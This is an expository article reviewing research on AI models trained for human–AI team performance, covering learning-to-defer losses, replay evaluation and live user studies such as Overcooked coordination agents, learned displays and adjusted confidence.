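# Live user studies of AI models trained for team performance

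## Training for the team, and how it was judged without live users, 2018–2021

In human–AI decision making, a person and an AI system both contribute to a single judgement, such as whether a tissue slide shows cancer or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Engineers usually use past cases with known answers to fit a *standard model*, which is trained only to be as accurate as possible on its own. Since about 2018, some machine-learning researchers have instead built *team-trained systems*. They design the model, the output it displays or the rule for handing cases over to maximise the joint result of person and AI, and they accept that the system may do worse alone.

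Researchers have tried training models for team performance because ordinary human–AI teams routinely do worse than the better of their two members. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) start from this observation in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier studies in which people received an AI's recommendations with explanations. In one, crowd workers trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. The other seven studies showed the same pattern.

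That example contains the main measures used in this subject. *Human alone* and *AI alone* are the shares of cases that each gets right separately. *Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct when the two work together. *Complementarity* means that team accuracy is higher than both solo figures, which is much harder to achieve than improving on the unaided person. A team-trained system must also be compared with the same people working with a standard model. If it doesn't beat that pairing, the special training hasn't helped, even if the team beats both solo figures.

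### Advice, deferral and the team loss

In the *advice setting*, the AI recommends and the person makes every final decision. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a repeating cycle: a case arrives, the AI suggests an answer, the person accepts it or decides otherwise, and a reward or penalty follows. The person can learn from these outcomes when to trust the suggestions. In *deferral*, the AI decides some cases, or advises on them, and leaves the others to the person. This is similar to *selective prediction*, in which the AI withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces selective prediction to a 1970 analysis of classifiers that are allowed to give no answer.

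Training a model means adjusting its parameters until a *loss*, a number that measures how bad its answers are, becomes as small as possible. Write x for a case, y for the correct answer, m(x) for the model's output and h(x) for the person's own judgement, and let ℓ be the penalty for giving a particular answer when the truth is y. The two objectives are then:

Standard loss = average over cases of ℓ( m(x), y )

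Team loss = average over cases of ℓ( f(x, m(x), h(x)), y )

The function f takes the case, the model's output and the person's judgement, and returns the final decision. The team loss depends only on that decision, so a wrong model output adds no loss if the person overrides it, and a correct one does not reduce the loss if the person ignores it. If people always copied the model, f would equal m(x) and the team loss would reduce to the standard loss. If they never looked at the model, f would equal h(x) and training could not change the result. Team training can therefore improve on standard training only when people follow the model on some cases and not others, and the designer has some idea which.

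How much the designer knows about f depends on the arrangement. Under deferral, the designer specifies most of f, since the final decision is m(x) when the rule keeps the case and h(x) when the rule hands it over. In the advice setting, f is determined by the person who reads the recommendation. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) accordingly writes the team's decision as a function whose parameters belong to the person. A designer who wants to minimise the team loss in the advice setting therefore has to guess this function first, using either a formula or a model fitted to data. Such a guess is called a *behaviour model*.

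### Learning to defer, with simulated and recorded people

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named the deferral version "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. They started from rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles the case instead. Their example is a melanoma detector that performs badly on a rare, unpigmented form of the disease. Rejection learning would have it refuse those cases, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable answer. So they replaced the fixed penalty with the downstream decision-maker's actual loss on each case, and showed that rejection learning is the special case in which this loss is constant.

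Madras and colleagues treated the decision-maker as a fixed black box with access to information that the model lacks. Real decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated the human decision-maker with a second classifier, trained under slightly different conditions. On COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending, this stand-in was given information on whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, and it erred on 24% of cases, against 29% for the baseline model. In another scenario, they imitated human inconsistency by flipping the stand-in's answers for younger defendants with 30% probability, which made it less accurate overall than the baseline model. The best deferring systems still outperformed both the stand-in and the baseline model by passing more of the older defendants to the stand-in, which was reliable on them. This result meets the definition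 of complementarity, although both partners were neural networks and neither could react to the other.

Recorded answers from real people entered with Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*. Their system first looks at a case and then chooses whether to pay a cost c to ask a person. Earlier practice had been to train the model alone and add the asking rule afterwards; they trained the two together. With q(x) standing for the tendency to ask, a number between 0 and 1, one version of their loss for each case is:

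ℓ( q(x)·h + (1 − q(x))·m(x), y ) + c·q(x)

Where q(x) is close to 1, the loss depends mostly on the person's answer h and hardly on the model's own. Training therefore uses the model's limited capacity mainly to improve its answers on the cases that the person will not see.

Wilder and colleagues used two collections of human answers. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes, and the researchers took one volunteer's label as the person's answer and the consensus of more than 30 as the truth. In CAMELYON16, pathologists working under realistic time pressure looked for breast-cancer metastases in slides of lymph nodes, and an expert with unlimited time supplied the truth. On galaxies, joint training cut the total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking the person) by an average of 39% for a one-layer model that estimated the value of each question, and by about 9%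 for two-layer versions. On the slides, when both kinds of error were weighted equally, the average gain was 4.5% for the smallest model and about 2% or less for larger ones. The gains shrank as the model grew, which makes sense because a model with spare capacity has less need to sacrifice accuracy on some cases to improve it on others.

On the slides, such gains came from a region that held 10% of the cases but more than 68% of the pathologists' errors. The separately trained model erred on 29% of the cases in that region and the jointly trained model on none. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more mistakes in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. The set had 127 slides, so 10% is only about thirteen, and the exact rates should carry little weight. The more important finding is that optimising for the team moves the model's mistakes onto the cases that people find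 obvious.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked on the mathematics. The quantity one would like to minimise is a plain count, the model's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the cases it hands over. Gradient-based training cannot work on a count, so practitioners minimise a smooth substitute and hope that it leads to the same place. Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one extra class beside the ordinary labels. In their substitute loss, p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and p(defer) the probability that it gives to deferring:

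−log p(y) − (1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0) · log p(defer)

On each training case, the loss gives the model credit for predicting the correct label, and also for deferring if the expert was right. This loss is provably *consistent*, which means that with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, minimizing it yields the ideal rule of deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. All the method needs to know about the expert is a sample of past decisions.

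Most of their experts were synthetic, such as one that is perfect on the first few image classes and guesses on the rest. The closest they came to using people was CIFAR10H, a dataset with fifty crowd-worker labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of the fifty labels at random, which gave an expert who was right 95.22% of the time. The combined system reached 96.29%, about one point better than the simulated annotator alone. A method that trained its parts separately and let the more confident one decide reached 95.09%. The combined system's model kept 52% of the images and got 99.2% of those right, so the simulated annotator was right on only about 93% of the images it received, which were the harder half.

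Much of the later theory built on this result. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists further substitute losses with stronger guarantees, as well as extensions to several experts and to predicting quantities.

### Accept or solve: a formula for the person

The advice setting needed a behaviour model, and Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, supplied a simple one. The person sees a recommendation with a confidence figure p and either accepts it or solves the case unaided. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving takes effort, which costs a further λ. The person who solves is right with probability a, the same on every case. The expected payoffs are:

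Accept: p − (1 − p)β

Solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ

A rational person accepts the model's output when the expected payoff from accepting is at least as large as the payoff from not accepting, which happens when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β). With a flawless person (a = 1), λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Raising β, the penalty for an error, to 5 raises the threshold to about 0.92, so the person checks far more. *Expected team utility* is the average payoff under this policy, and Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise it directly. Below the threshold, the model's output doesn't affect the payoff, so the training signal is zero. They therefore had to start from a fully trained standard model for training to change the model at all.

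This behaviour model makes strong assumptions about the person, who must be equally good at every case, read the confidence figure as a true probability, do the arithmetic, and leave the decision entirely to the AI above the threshold. The evaluation used only the formula, with no human answers, recorded or otherwise.

Even on those terms, the results were mixed. On MIMIC, a set of hospital records used to predict death in hospital, a linear model trained for the team lost 0.4 points of accuracy (from 88.1%), while expected team utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But empirical utility, which scores each decision by whether it was right or wrong, fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The two measures can diverge because expected utility gives credit in proportion to the confidence placed on the correct answer, so a model can raise it by becoming more confident without making more correct decisions. Empirical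 utility fell on all four real datasets, with both linear models and small neural networks. The mismatch persisted when Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively over simple two-feature models to see whether poor optimisation was the cause.

On a set of credit-risk records from the company FICO, the optimised linear model's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 48.2%, while expected utility rose slightly, to 0.500. That is exactly the utility of a person who solves every case correctly, with 0.5 deducted for solving each one. Training had made the model uncertain about every case, which under the formula sends them all to the person, so the team did slightly better without using its AI.

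Bansal and colleagues called evaluation with human subjects an important next step and asked whether their simple model of behaviour would be enough to produce gains in practice. The same question applies to the three deferral papers.

### Replay evaluation

The tests on Galaxy Zoo, CAMELYON16 and CIFAR10H use a common procedure called *replay evaluation*, which estimates team accuracy offline by combining model outputs with human answers that researchers recorded earlier or simulated. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes the usual form, in which researchers collect independent decisions from people and from the AI on all cases, then simulate ways of combining them.

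1. People answer a set of cases without any AI, and the researchers store each answer beside the correct one.
2. The researchers train the model, and the hand-over rule if there is one, on part of the set.
3. On the remaining cases they run the finished system. Where the rule keeps a case, they score the model's output.
4. Where the rule hands a case over, they look up what the person answered in step 1, or draw one of several stored answers at random, and score that.
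5. They average the scores and compare the result with human alone and AI alone on the same cases.

In the advice setting, step 4 needs an addition because people gave the stored answers unaided, so the answers don't show how they respond to a recommendation. The behaviour model has to choose, case by case, between the stored answer and the AI model's.

Replay costs almost nothing once the answers exist, and it lets researchers compare dozens of systems on identical cases. A system that fails on replay is a poor candidate for an expensive experiment. Researchers can also use replay to estimate the highest accuracy a hand-over rule could reach, as Bondi and colleagues did for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%, while choosing perfectly between the two would have reached 99.4%.

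The weakness is in step 4. Looking up an old answer is legitimate only if the person would give the same answer now, knowing they were part of a team. Bondi and colleagues identified this assumption in most of the earlier work on selective prediction and noted that the people whose labels Wilder and colleagues used did not know, while labelling, that they belonged to any human–AI team. People also gave their answers on an ordinary mix of cases, whereas a working hand-over rule sends them a deliberately harder mix, like the images in the CIFAR10H experiment. The stored answers therefore cannot show how someone performs after an hour of only difficult cases.

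### What can change when people are present

Behaviour models are meant to predict *reliance*, meaning how often people follow the AI's output, but reliance changes with features of the system that the formula leaves out. In the 2021 study of explanations, which had 1,626 participants, Bansal and colleagues found that adding an explanation made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The explanation changed the function f, although the model and its accuracy stayed the same.

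Bondi and colleagues cite psychological work in which people devote more or less attention to a task as its demands and their own motivation change. People who know that a machine has handled the routine cases may concentrate harder on the rest, or may relax because the machine seems competent, and researchers cannot tell from stored answers which would happen.

How much people trust an AI depends on which of its mistakes they notice. Amin and colleagues built a behaviour model based on experiments in which trust fell mainly when the AI contradicted people on cases where they felt sure. In their model, a person who is confident keeps their own judgement. A person who is unsure follows the AI with a probability equal to one minus the rate at which it disagrees with them on the confident cases. People would therefore be less likely to follow an AI on hard cases if it had given up accuracy on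 easy ones.

Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that people also learn where an AI fails and act on it. In their game, online workers judged whether objects on a virtual assembly line were defective. A worker could accept the AI's label, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or compute the true answer and earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average, and workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers received an AI that was 85% accurate but failed on new kinds of object. They ended up with lower scores than workers would have had with the old, less accurate version. The experimenters had designed the AI's errors by hand to be simple enough to learn, so we can infer little about real classifiers from the size of the effect. Still,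 the experiment is live evidence of this learning, which a replay of old answers cannot include.

### A worked example

A made-up example shows how much can depend on this. Of 100 cases, 60 are easy and 40 are hard. The person is right on 95% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, while a standard model is right on 90% and 70%. A team-trained model gives up accuracy on the easy cases to gain it on the hard ones, and is right on 70% and 85%. Suppose first that people use their own judgement on every easy case and follow the AI on every hard one. Then suppose that the team-trained model's errors on easy cases put people off, so they follow it on only half of the hard cases, while they follow the standard model on 90% of them.

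| | Right on 60 easy cases | Right on 40 hard cases | Right alone | Team, AI followed on all hard cases | Team, AI followed on some hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 57 | 20 | 77 | – | – |
| Standard model | 54 | 28 | 82 | 85 | 84.2 (followed on 90%) |
| Team-trained model | 42 | 34 | 76 | 91 | 84 (followed on 50%) |

Replay with the first assumption gives a gain of six points from team training. Under the second, the gain disappears, although the models and the person's unaided skill are the same. If people follow the AI on a share r of the hard cases, the team gets 77 + 8r right with the standard model and 77 + 14r with the team-trained one. If people follow the standard model on 90% of the hard cases, the team-trained model does better only if they follow it on more than about 51%.

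Half is a severe figure, and the rule of Amin and colleagues gives a milder one. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, the person feels sure on exactly the easy cases, and the person and the model make mistakes independently. The standard model disagrees with the person on 14% of easy cases and the team-trained model on 32%, so people follow them on 86% and 68% of the hard cases. The team scores about 83.9 with the standard model and 86.5 with the team-trained one. Under that rule team training still helps, but the gain is less than half of that estimated by replay.

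People may also follow the AI on easy cases, where they ought to rely on themselves. If they do this on a fifth of the easy cases, the team with the standard model loses 0.6 of a point and the team with the team-trained model loses 3. A team whose model specialises in hard cases loses more when people rely on the model too much or too little. Strict deferral largely removes this problem, because people never see the model's answers on the cases they handle, but it is still unclear whether they would get 95% of the easy cases right.

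### Four things to optimise

Only a *live study*, an experiment in which new participants make decisions while using the system being tested, can show which of these numbers apply. Experimenters divide participants among *arms*, the conditions they want to compare. The useful comparison depends on which part of the system the designers optimised, and live studies fall into four groups on that basis.

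Some designers optimised the classifier's weights, the internal parameters that determine its answers. They did this for the expected-utility model of 2020 and for a later classifier that Mahmood, Lu and Yin built in 2024 around the person's own confidence. The relevant comparison is with a standard model shown with an identical interface, because any difference in results must then come from the training objective.

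In other work, the designers kept the model's answers the same and optimised the display, such as how high a confidence figure to show or which picture or summary to include. The natural comparison is the same model with a plain display.

A third group optimised the policy for giving help or handing over to a person. Some of these policies are deferral rules, such as the one Bondi and colleagues used, which passes a photograph to a person when the model's score falls between two tuned thresholds. Others guide people on when to use a model that is itself left unchanged. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* gives people learned recommendations to ignore the AI's advice, adopt it, or combine it with their own reasoning. Studies of these policies need one arm in which help is always available and another in which it never is, because a policy may do no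 better than one of those. Some systems, including that of Wilder and colleagues, train the model and the policy together, so the choice of arms determines which of the two a live study tests.

In the last group of studies, experimenters impose an ideal rule without optimising anything, and observe how people react. The rule may use knowledge no deployed system would have, such as which predictions would mislead the person. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, for instance, clinicians made more false-negative errors when told that the AI had withheld its prediction. A gain under an ideal rule is probably close to the most a real rule could achieve, because a real rule would sometimes withhold the wrong predictions. A harmful reaction is harder to dismiss, because it occurred even though the rule made no mistakes.

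## First live tests: cooperative games, learned displays and adjusted confidence, 2019–2022

One of the earliest live tests of a system trained with a model of its human partner used a video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns the pair 20 points. Both players move at the same time and nobody makes a final decision, so team performance is measured by the points the pair earns in 400 time steps rather than by accuracy.

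### Partners for a cooking game

Game-playing programs, or agents, often learn by *reinforcement learning*, trying out moves and favouring those that raise the score. In *self-play*, an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help, but in a cooperative game both players lose points when the agent's partner does something unexpected. Carroll and colleagues saw this in a game kitchen with two pots. Agents trained by self-play used only the top pot, whereas people used both, so an agent would wait for soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one.

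Self-play serves as standard training in this experiment. For the team-trained alternative, Carroll and colleagues needed a behaviour model, so they recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and fitted a model to each half by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict a person's next move from the current state of the game. One model was the practice partner for a reinforcement-learning agent, and the other stood in for a human at test time, much as stored answers do in replay evaluation.

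The self-play agents scored far lower with this stand-in than with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. The same was true of three agents trained together as a small population. The agent trained with the human model did much better than either.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. Each worker played all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat both other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good. Carroll and colleagues published the average scores only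 as a chart and described the effect as weaker than in simulation.

They suspect the effect was weaker because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agent always carried its soup out by the same route, even when the other cook stood in the way. People worked this out and moved, but the simulated human could not learn and kept colliding with the agent. The gain from team training in Overcooked therefore probably shrank because people got more out of the standard system than the simulated human did in the offline test, whereas in the previous section's worked example it shrank because people reacted badly to the team-trained model.

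After the live study, Carroll and colleagues found better training settings and updated the simulations, but they did not rerun the live study. The simulated and live results therefore describe slightly different agents, which may explain some of the gap between them. They also dropped 41 of a possible 300 live games because participants had spent them getting in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would respond. With those games included, the advantage over population training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play just missed the usual threshold (p = .06). The exclusions were spread fairly evenly, at 11 to 15 per agent, so they probably didn't create the result. However, they removed some of the reactions to the agent that a live study is supposed to measure.

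It is also unclear whether the human model caused the gain. Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility that an erratic practice partner helps by exposing an agent to more situations, even if the partner doesn't resemble a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population had not helped. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried a much more varied population. They trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of its training. Then they trained one new agent to work with all the copies, which ranged from beginners to experts.

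In an online study, 114 people each played with agents from every training method. The new agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, by population training, or with a cloned human as in 2019, and participants preferred it as a partner. In tests with a simulated human, the agent's team averaged 10.6 deliveries per game when its practice partners had included the saved copies, and 4.7 when they had all been fully trained. The cloned human used to train that last agent was based on only five recorded games per kitchen, so the agent may have been a weak example of its kind, although Strouse and colleagues found its results comparable to those of 2019 (better in three kitchens and worse in two).

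Models trained to imitate human players also have limits as test partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) showed that games played by such models do not cover the range of human play, for instance in how the two cooks divide up the deliveries. Overcooked researchers have continued to run live tests. For *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 130 students each played five pairs of games. Each pair had one game with the new agent and one with a rival, and the students did not know the names of the algorithms.

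### Modelling what people infer about the agent

The cloned partners in Overcooked also could not work out what the agent was trying to do. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) built agents for partners who watch the agent's moves and adjust their own plans in response. In the simpler of their two versions of the game, the person and the agent each move around their own six-by-six grid with a star and a triangle on it. They earn points only if both reach the same symbol. They cannot communicate, but each sees the other's moves.

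Yu and colleagues compared three agents. One learned by self-play. The behaviour-based agent practised with a cloned human, which they had fitted to about 70,000 moves by 160 workers and which predicted 84% of new workers' moves correctly. The belief-based agent practised with a partner that also estimates which symbol the agent is heading for. This partner updates its estimate after every move by Bayes' rule:

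belief(goal) ∝ prior(goal) × product over the moves so far of π(move | position, goal)

Here π is the cloned human model, so the partner assumes the agent moves as a person with the same goal would. If people heading for the star usually go up first, seeing the agent move up makes the partner think the star is more likely to be its goal.

In simulation, every agent did best with the kind of partner it had practised with. The table shows the average rewards.

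| Simulated partner | Self-play agent | Behaviour-based agent | Belief-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Cloned human | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Cloned human that infers goals | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

These figures don't show which agent a designer should use, because the belief-based agent is the best of the three if people infer goals and the worst if they behave like the plain clone. To find out, Yu and colleagues divided 300 Mechanical Turk workers among the three agents, and each worker played 20 games. The belief-based agent did best, well ahead of the behaviour-based one (p < .0001). The behaviour-based and self-play agents also differed significantly (p = .017).

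The result is a little surprising, because people were poor at reading goals. In a separate experiment, workers asked which of two symbols an agent was heading for were right 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The belief-based agent seems to have succeeded by making its goal easier to see. In one layout from a larger experiment, which Yu and colleagues chose to illustrate the difference, it moved upwards to signal that it preferred the star, and 10 of 12 participants also went to the star. The self-play agent moved downwards, which revealed little about its goal, and only 5 of 13 participants ended up at that goal. In another layout, where most of the agents waited for the person to commit, the self-play and belief-based agents did about equally well.

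The larger experiment tested five agents, including one trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues, with 400 workers on an eight-by-eight grid shared by both players. The belief-based agent again performed best. The behaviour-based agent did not differ significantly from the one trained by Strouse's method, so modelling how people move gave no measurable advantage over varied practice without human data, whereas modelling how people respond to the agent did. These games suit the belief-based approach unusually well, since guessing the partner's goal is most of the difficulty.

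### Displays learned from people's answers

In the game studies, the researchers fitted a model of people once and then kept it fixed while they trained the agent. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, went back to people repeatedly during training. Their system gives no recommendation. It turns each case into a picture, and the person decides with the help of the picture. If φ(x) is the picture for case x and h(φ(x)) is the decision of a person who sees it, with y and ℓ as before, the system should minimise:

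average over cases of ℓ( h(φ(x)), y )

This is a team loss in which the display is the only part that training can change. To reduce it by gradient-based training, one has to know how a small change in the picture would change the person's decision, and nobody has a formula for that. Hilgard and colleagues used a small neural network, which they call "h-hat", as a temporary substitute for the person. Training goes round in a loop:

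1. People see the current pictures and make decisions.
2. The researchers fit h-hat to these decisions.
3. They hold h-hat fixed and adjust the pictures until h-hat makes better decisions.
4. They show people the new pictures and start again.

H-hat only has to predict roughly how people respond to pictures similar to the current ones, because new answers replace the old ones in the next round. This avoids the main weakness of replay evaluation. The method still assumes that people respond consistently to a given picture.

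The first test used clouds of 40 points in three dimensions. Seen from the right angle, each cloud forms an X or an O, and from most other angles it looks like noise. The system had to learn the angle from the answers of 12 computer science students, who labelled 15 plots per round. After a practice phase, the students were right on 68% of plots in the first test round, when the angle was random, and on 91% by the fifth. They never saw a prediction or learned whether they had been right.

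The improvement is large, but the study's design probably exaggerates it. All the students used the adapting system, so there was no comparison group that continued with a fixed angle. The program also stopped as soon as a student got a whole test round right, which nine of the 12 did. Someone who is right on 90% of plots has about a one-in-five chance of a perfect round of 15, so some of the nine may have been lucky and would have scored lower in another round.

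The second test was closer to a practical decision. Mechanical Turk workers saw details of real loans from the company Lending Club and decided whether to approve them. A computer-generated face beside the details represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant. The system controlled features of the face such as happiness, trustworthiness, apparent age and eye direction. Nobody told the workers what any expression meant. In the first round, about five workers judged each of 400 loans. Later rounds used 200 loans each, and new workers joined every time. The workers made about 6,000 decisions in total.

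At first the faces were arbitrary, and workers who saw them did worse than workers who saw only the loan details, because they were paying attention to advice that contained no information. After six rounds, workers with the faces were right on 69% of loans, against 57.5% for those with only the details. Workers who saw an ordinary model's estimated probability did about one percentage point better than those with the faces. The model alone was right 73% of the time, so the team did not reach complementarity.

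Hilgard and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use the faces differently from a displayed probability, not whether the faces would produce more accurate decisions. They chose crowd workers for convenience and expected them, as non-experts, to follow predictions. There is some evidence that workers did use the faces differently. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the faces among loans that h-hat would have classed the same way, so the faces contained more information than a yes-or-no prediction. Workers with faces also reported using the loan data at least as much as the advice 83% of the time, compared with 47% for workers who saw the probability. If those reports are accurate, workers with faces kept using their own judgement, although it did not improve accuracy on this task.

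Training on crowd workers was difficult. Bonuses made no meaningful difference to performance, the mix of workers changed over time, and Hilgard and colleagues cite research in which about a quarter of workers multitasked or took breaks. All this adds noise to the answers h-hat learns from.

Hilgard and colleagues did report complementarity in a third experiment, but it used simulated doctors instead of human participants. The doctors knew how long each patient had waited before coming to hospital, and the model did not. A standard model compensates by using race and income, which correlate with delay, so a doctor who then adds the delay counts it twice. With simulated doctors who always did this, the standard model's team was right on 67% of patients, against 89% for the model alone. The team-trained model stopped using race and income, and its team was right on every patient. The mechanism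 is plausible, but the researchers wrote the simulated doctors' rules, so the result is weak evidence of how real doctors would use such a model.

A later study, *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), compared a trained display with a standard one on new people, a comparison missing from the scatterplot test. Workers recruited through Prolific classified images with the help of similar, already labelled examples. The system picked the examples using either a standard model's measure of similarity or one designed to be compatible with human perception. With 30 workers in each condition, people were significantly more accurate with examples chosen using the human-compatible measure, whether the researchers used a neutral or a persuasive selection rule. This agreed with the offline results from synthetic users.

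### Confidence adjusted to a fitted model of the user

Researchers can also leave the advice alone and change only the confidence shown with it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) did this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using a model of human behaviour fitted to real responses. A *calibrated* adviser's stated confidence matches its record, so it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked whether people might decide better with an adviser that exaggerates its confidence.

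Participants answered 32 questions, each with two possible answers, on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level based on census details. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale that ran from certain of one answer to certain of the other, with "uncertain" in the middle. Then a marker on the same scale showed the advice, and they could move the pointer again.

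Vodrahalli and colleagues averaged the answers of an earlier group who had worked without advice, and used the result as the adviser in place of a trained AI model. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, so this adviser was right on 90% of paintings, compared with 64% for individual participants. On the other subjects, its lead ranged from about 5 to 17 percentage points. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, differing from its accuracy by 7 percentage points on average.

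Vodrahalli and colleagues built a two-stage behaviour model from 7,871 answers by 246 people. *Activation* is whether a person moves the pointer noticeably after seeing the advice, which happened about half the time. *Integration* is how far they move it if they do. A small neural network predicts each stage from the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and personal details such as age, education and opinion of AI. For people left out of the fitting, the integration model explained 73% of the variation in how far answers moved. The activation model was less precise. Given one answer that a person changed and one that they left alone, it rated the changed one as more likely to change just over 81% of the time.

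Unlike the accept-or-solve formula of Bansal and colleagues, this model uses data to estimate how people respond to confidence, and it allows for people moving partway towards the advice.

The next step was to adjust the display. Let A be the adviser's confidence written as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. A is zero when the adviser is undecided, and its sign shows which answer the adviser favours. The person sees the probability

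g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) · (α|A| + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence equals the original. Raising α makes the displayed confidence grow faster as the original rises, and β adds a fixed amount in favour of the recommended answer. The recommended answer never changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% confidence appears as 80%, 90% appears as 96%, and no advice appears with less than 73%.

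To choose α and β, Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the behaviour model fixed and minimised a team loss over the recorded answers. For each answer, p is the predicted probability of activation, r₁ the person's initial response, r₂ the predicted revised response, and L a loss that punishes confident mistakes most heavily:

(1 − p) · L(r₁, y) + p · L(r₂, y)

Both p and r₂ depend on the displayed confidence, so they change with α and β. Because the fitted β was large, the best display under the behaviour model jumps from favouring one answer to favouring the other fairly confidently, with almost no values in between.

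Exaggerating an adviser's confidence can help people make better decisions. Suppose a person is 70% sure of their answer, is right 70% of the time in such cases, and follows advice only if it looks at least 10 points more confident than they are. An adviser that is right 78% of the time and displays 78% will not persuade them. If it displays 81%, they switch and are right more often. Exaggeration does harm when it persuades the person to follow an adviser less reliable than they are.

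Vodrahalli and colleagues used the behaviour model to forecast the effect of the adjusted display, then recruited 50 new American participants for each of the four tasks and randomly gave each person the original or the adjusted display. Each arm of each task had around 25 people, a small sample for detecting gains of one or two percentage points. They repeated the test in the United Kingdom with the paintings and the cities, again with 50 people per task. The table gives the change in each measure from the original to the adjusted display, in percentage points.

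| | Accuracy of the advice | Change in final accuracy | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, advice as given in the experiments | 79% | +1.9 | +9.1 |
| Forecast, advice made more accurate | 85% | +3.1 | +11.1 |
| Live, United States, four tasks | 78–90% | higher on nearly all tasks | +3.3 on average |
| Live, United Kingdom, paintings | 90% | +8.5 | +10.1 |
| Live, United Kingdom, cities | 87% | +1.7 | +16.9 |

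The forecast correctly predicted the direction of the changes but was poor at predicting their size. In the United States, activation rose by only about a third as much as predicted. In the United Kingdom, it rose by 14.3 points over the two tasks together, which was more than predicted. Accuracy on British cities rose by less than the forecast for 85% accurate advice, while accuracy on paintings rose by almost three times as much. Activation was also a poor indicator of accuracy. British participants changed their responses far more often on the cities but gained very little accuracy, probably because activation includes moving the pointer further towards an answer that was already right.

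Vodrahalli and colleagues published the American accuracy results as a chart and tested the difference between the displays on the combined American and British data (p = .009). The British data came only from the two tasks with the most accurate advice, where gains were likely to be largest, so the combined test somewhat favours the method. The evidence for an effect on confidence was much stronger. People became more confident in correct answers, by about the amount forecast.

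The gains were larger on tasks with more accurate advice, both in the forecast and in the American results. This is what one would expect if the adjusted display simply moves people towards the adviser, since the adviser was better than the people it advised in all four tasks. People could improve by trusting the advice more, without learning when to trust it. On paintings, a person who copied every recommendation would have been right 90% of the time.

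A smaller experiment supports this reading. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave each of 100 people one of four displays for the painting task. Two always showed the same confidence, one moderate and one high, so people couldn't see how sure the adviser was of each answer. After adjusting for differences in people's initial answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original display, 28.5 with the optimised one, 26.5 with constant moderate confidence and 29.1 with constant high confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues still preferred the optimised display because more people responded to it, but constant high confidence, which needs no behaviour model, did just as well on accuracy. Without this adjustment, the group with the optimised display finished at 82.7%, well below the adviser alone, so there was no complementarity here either.

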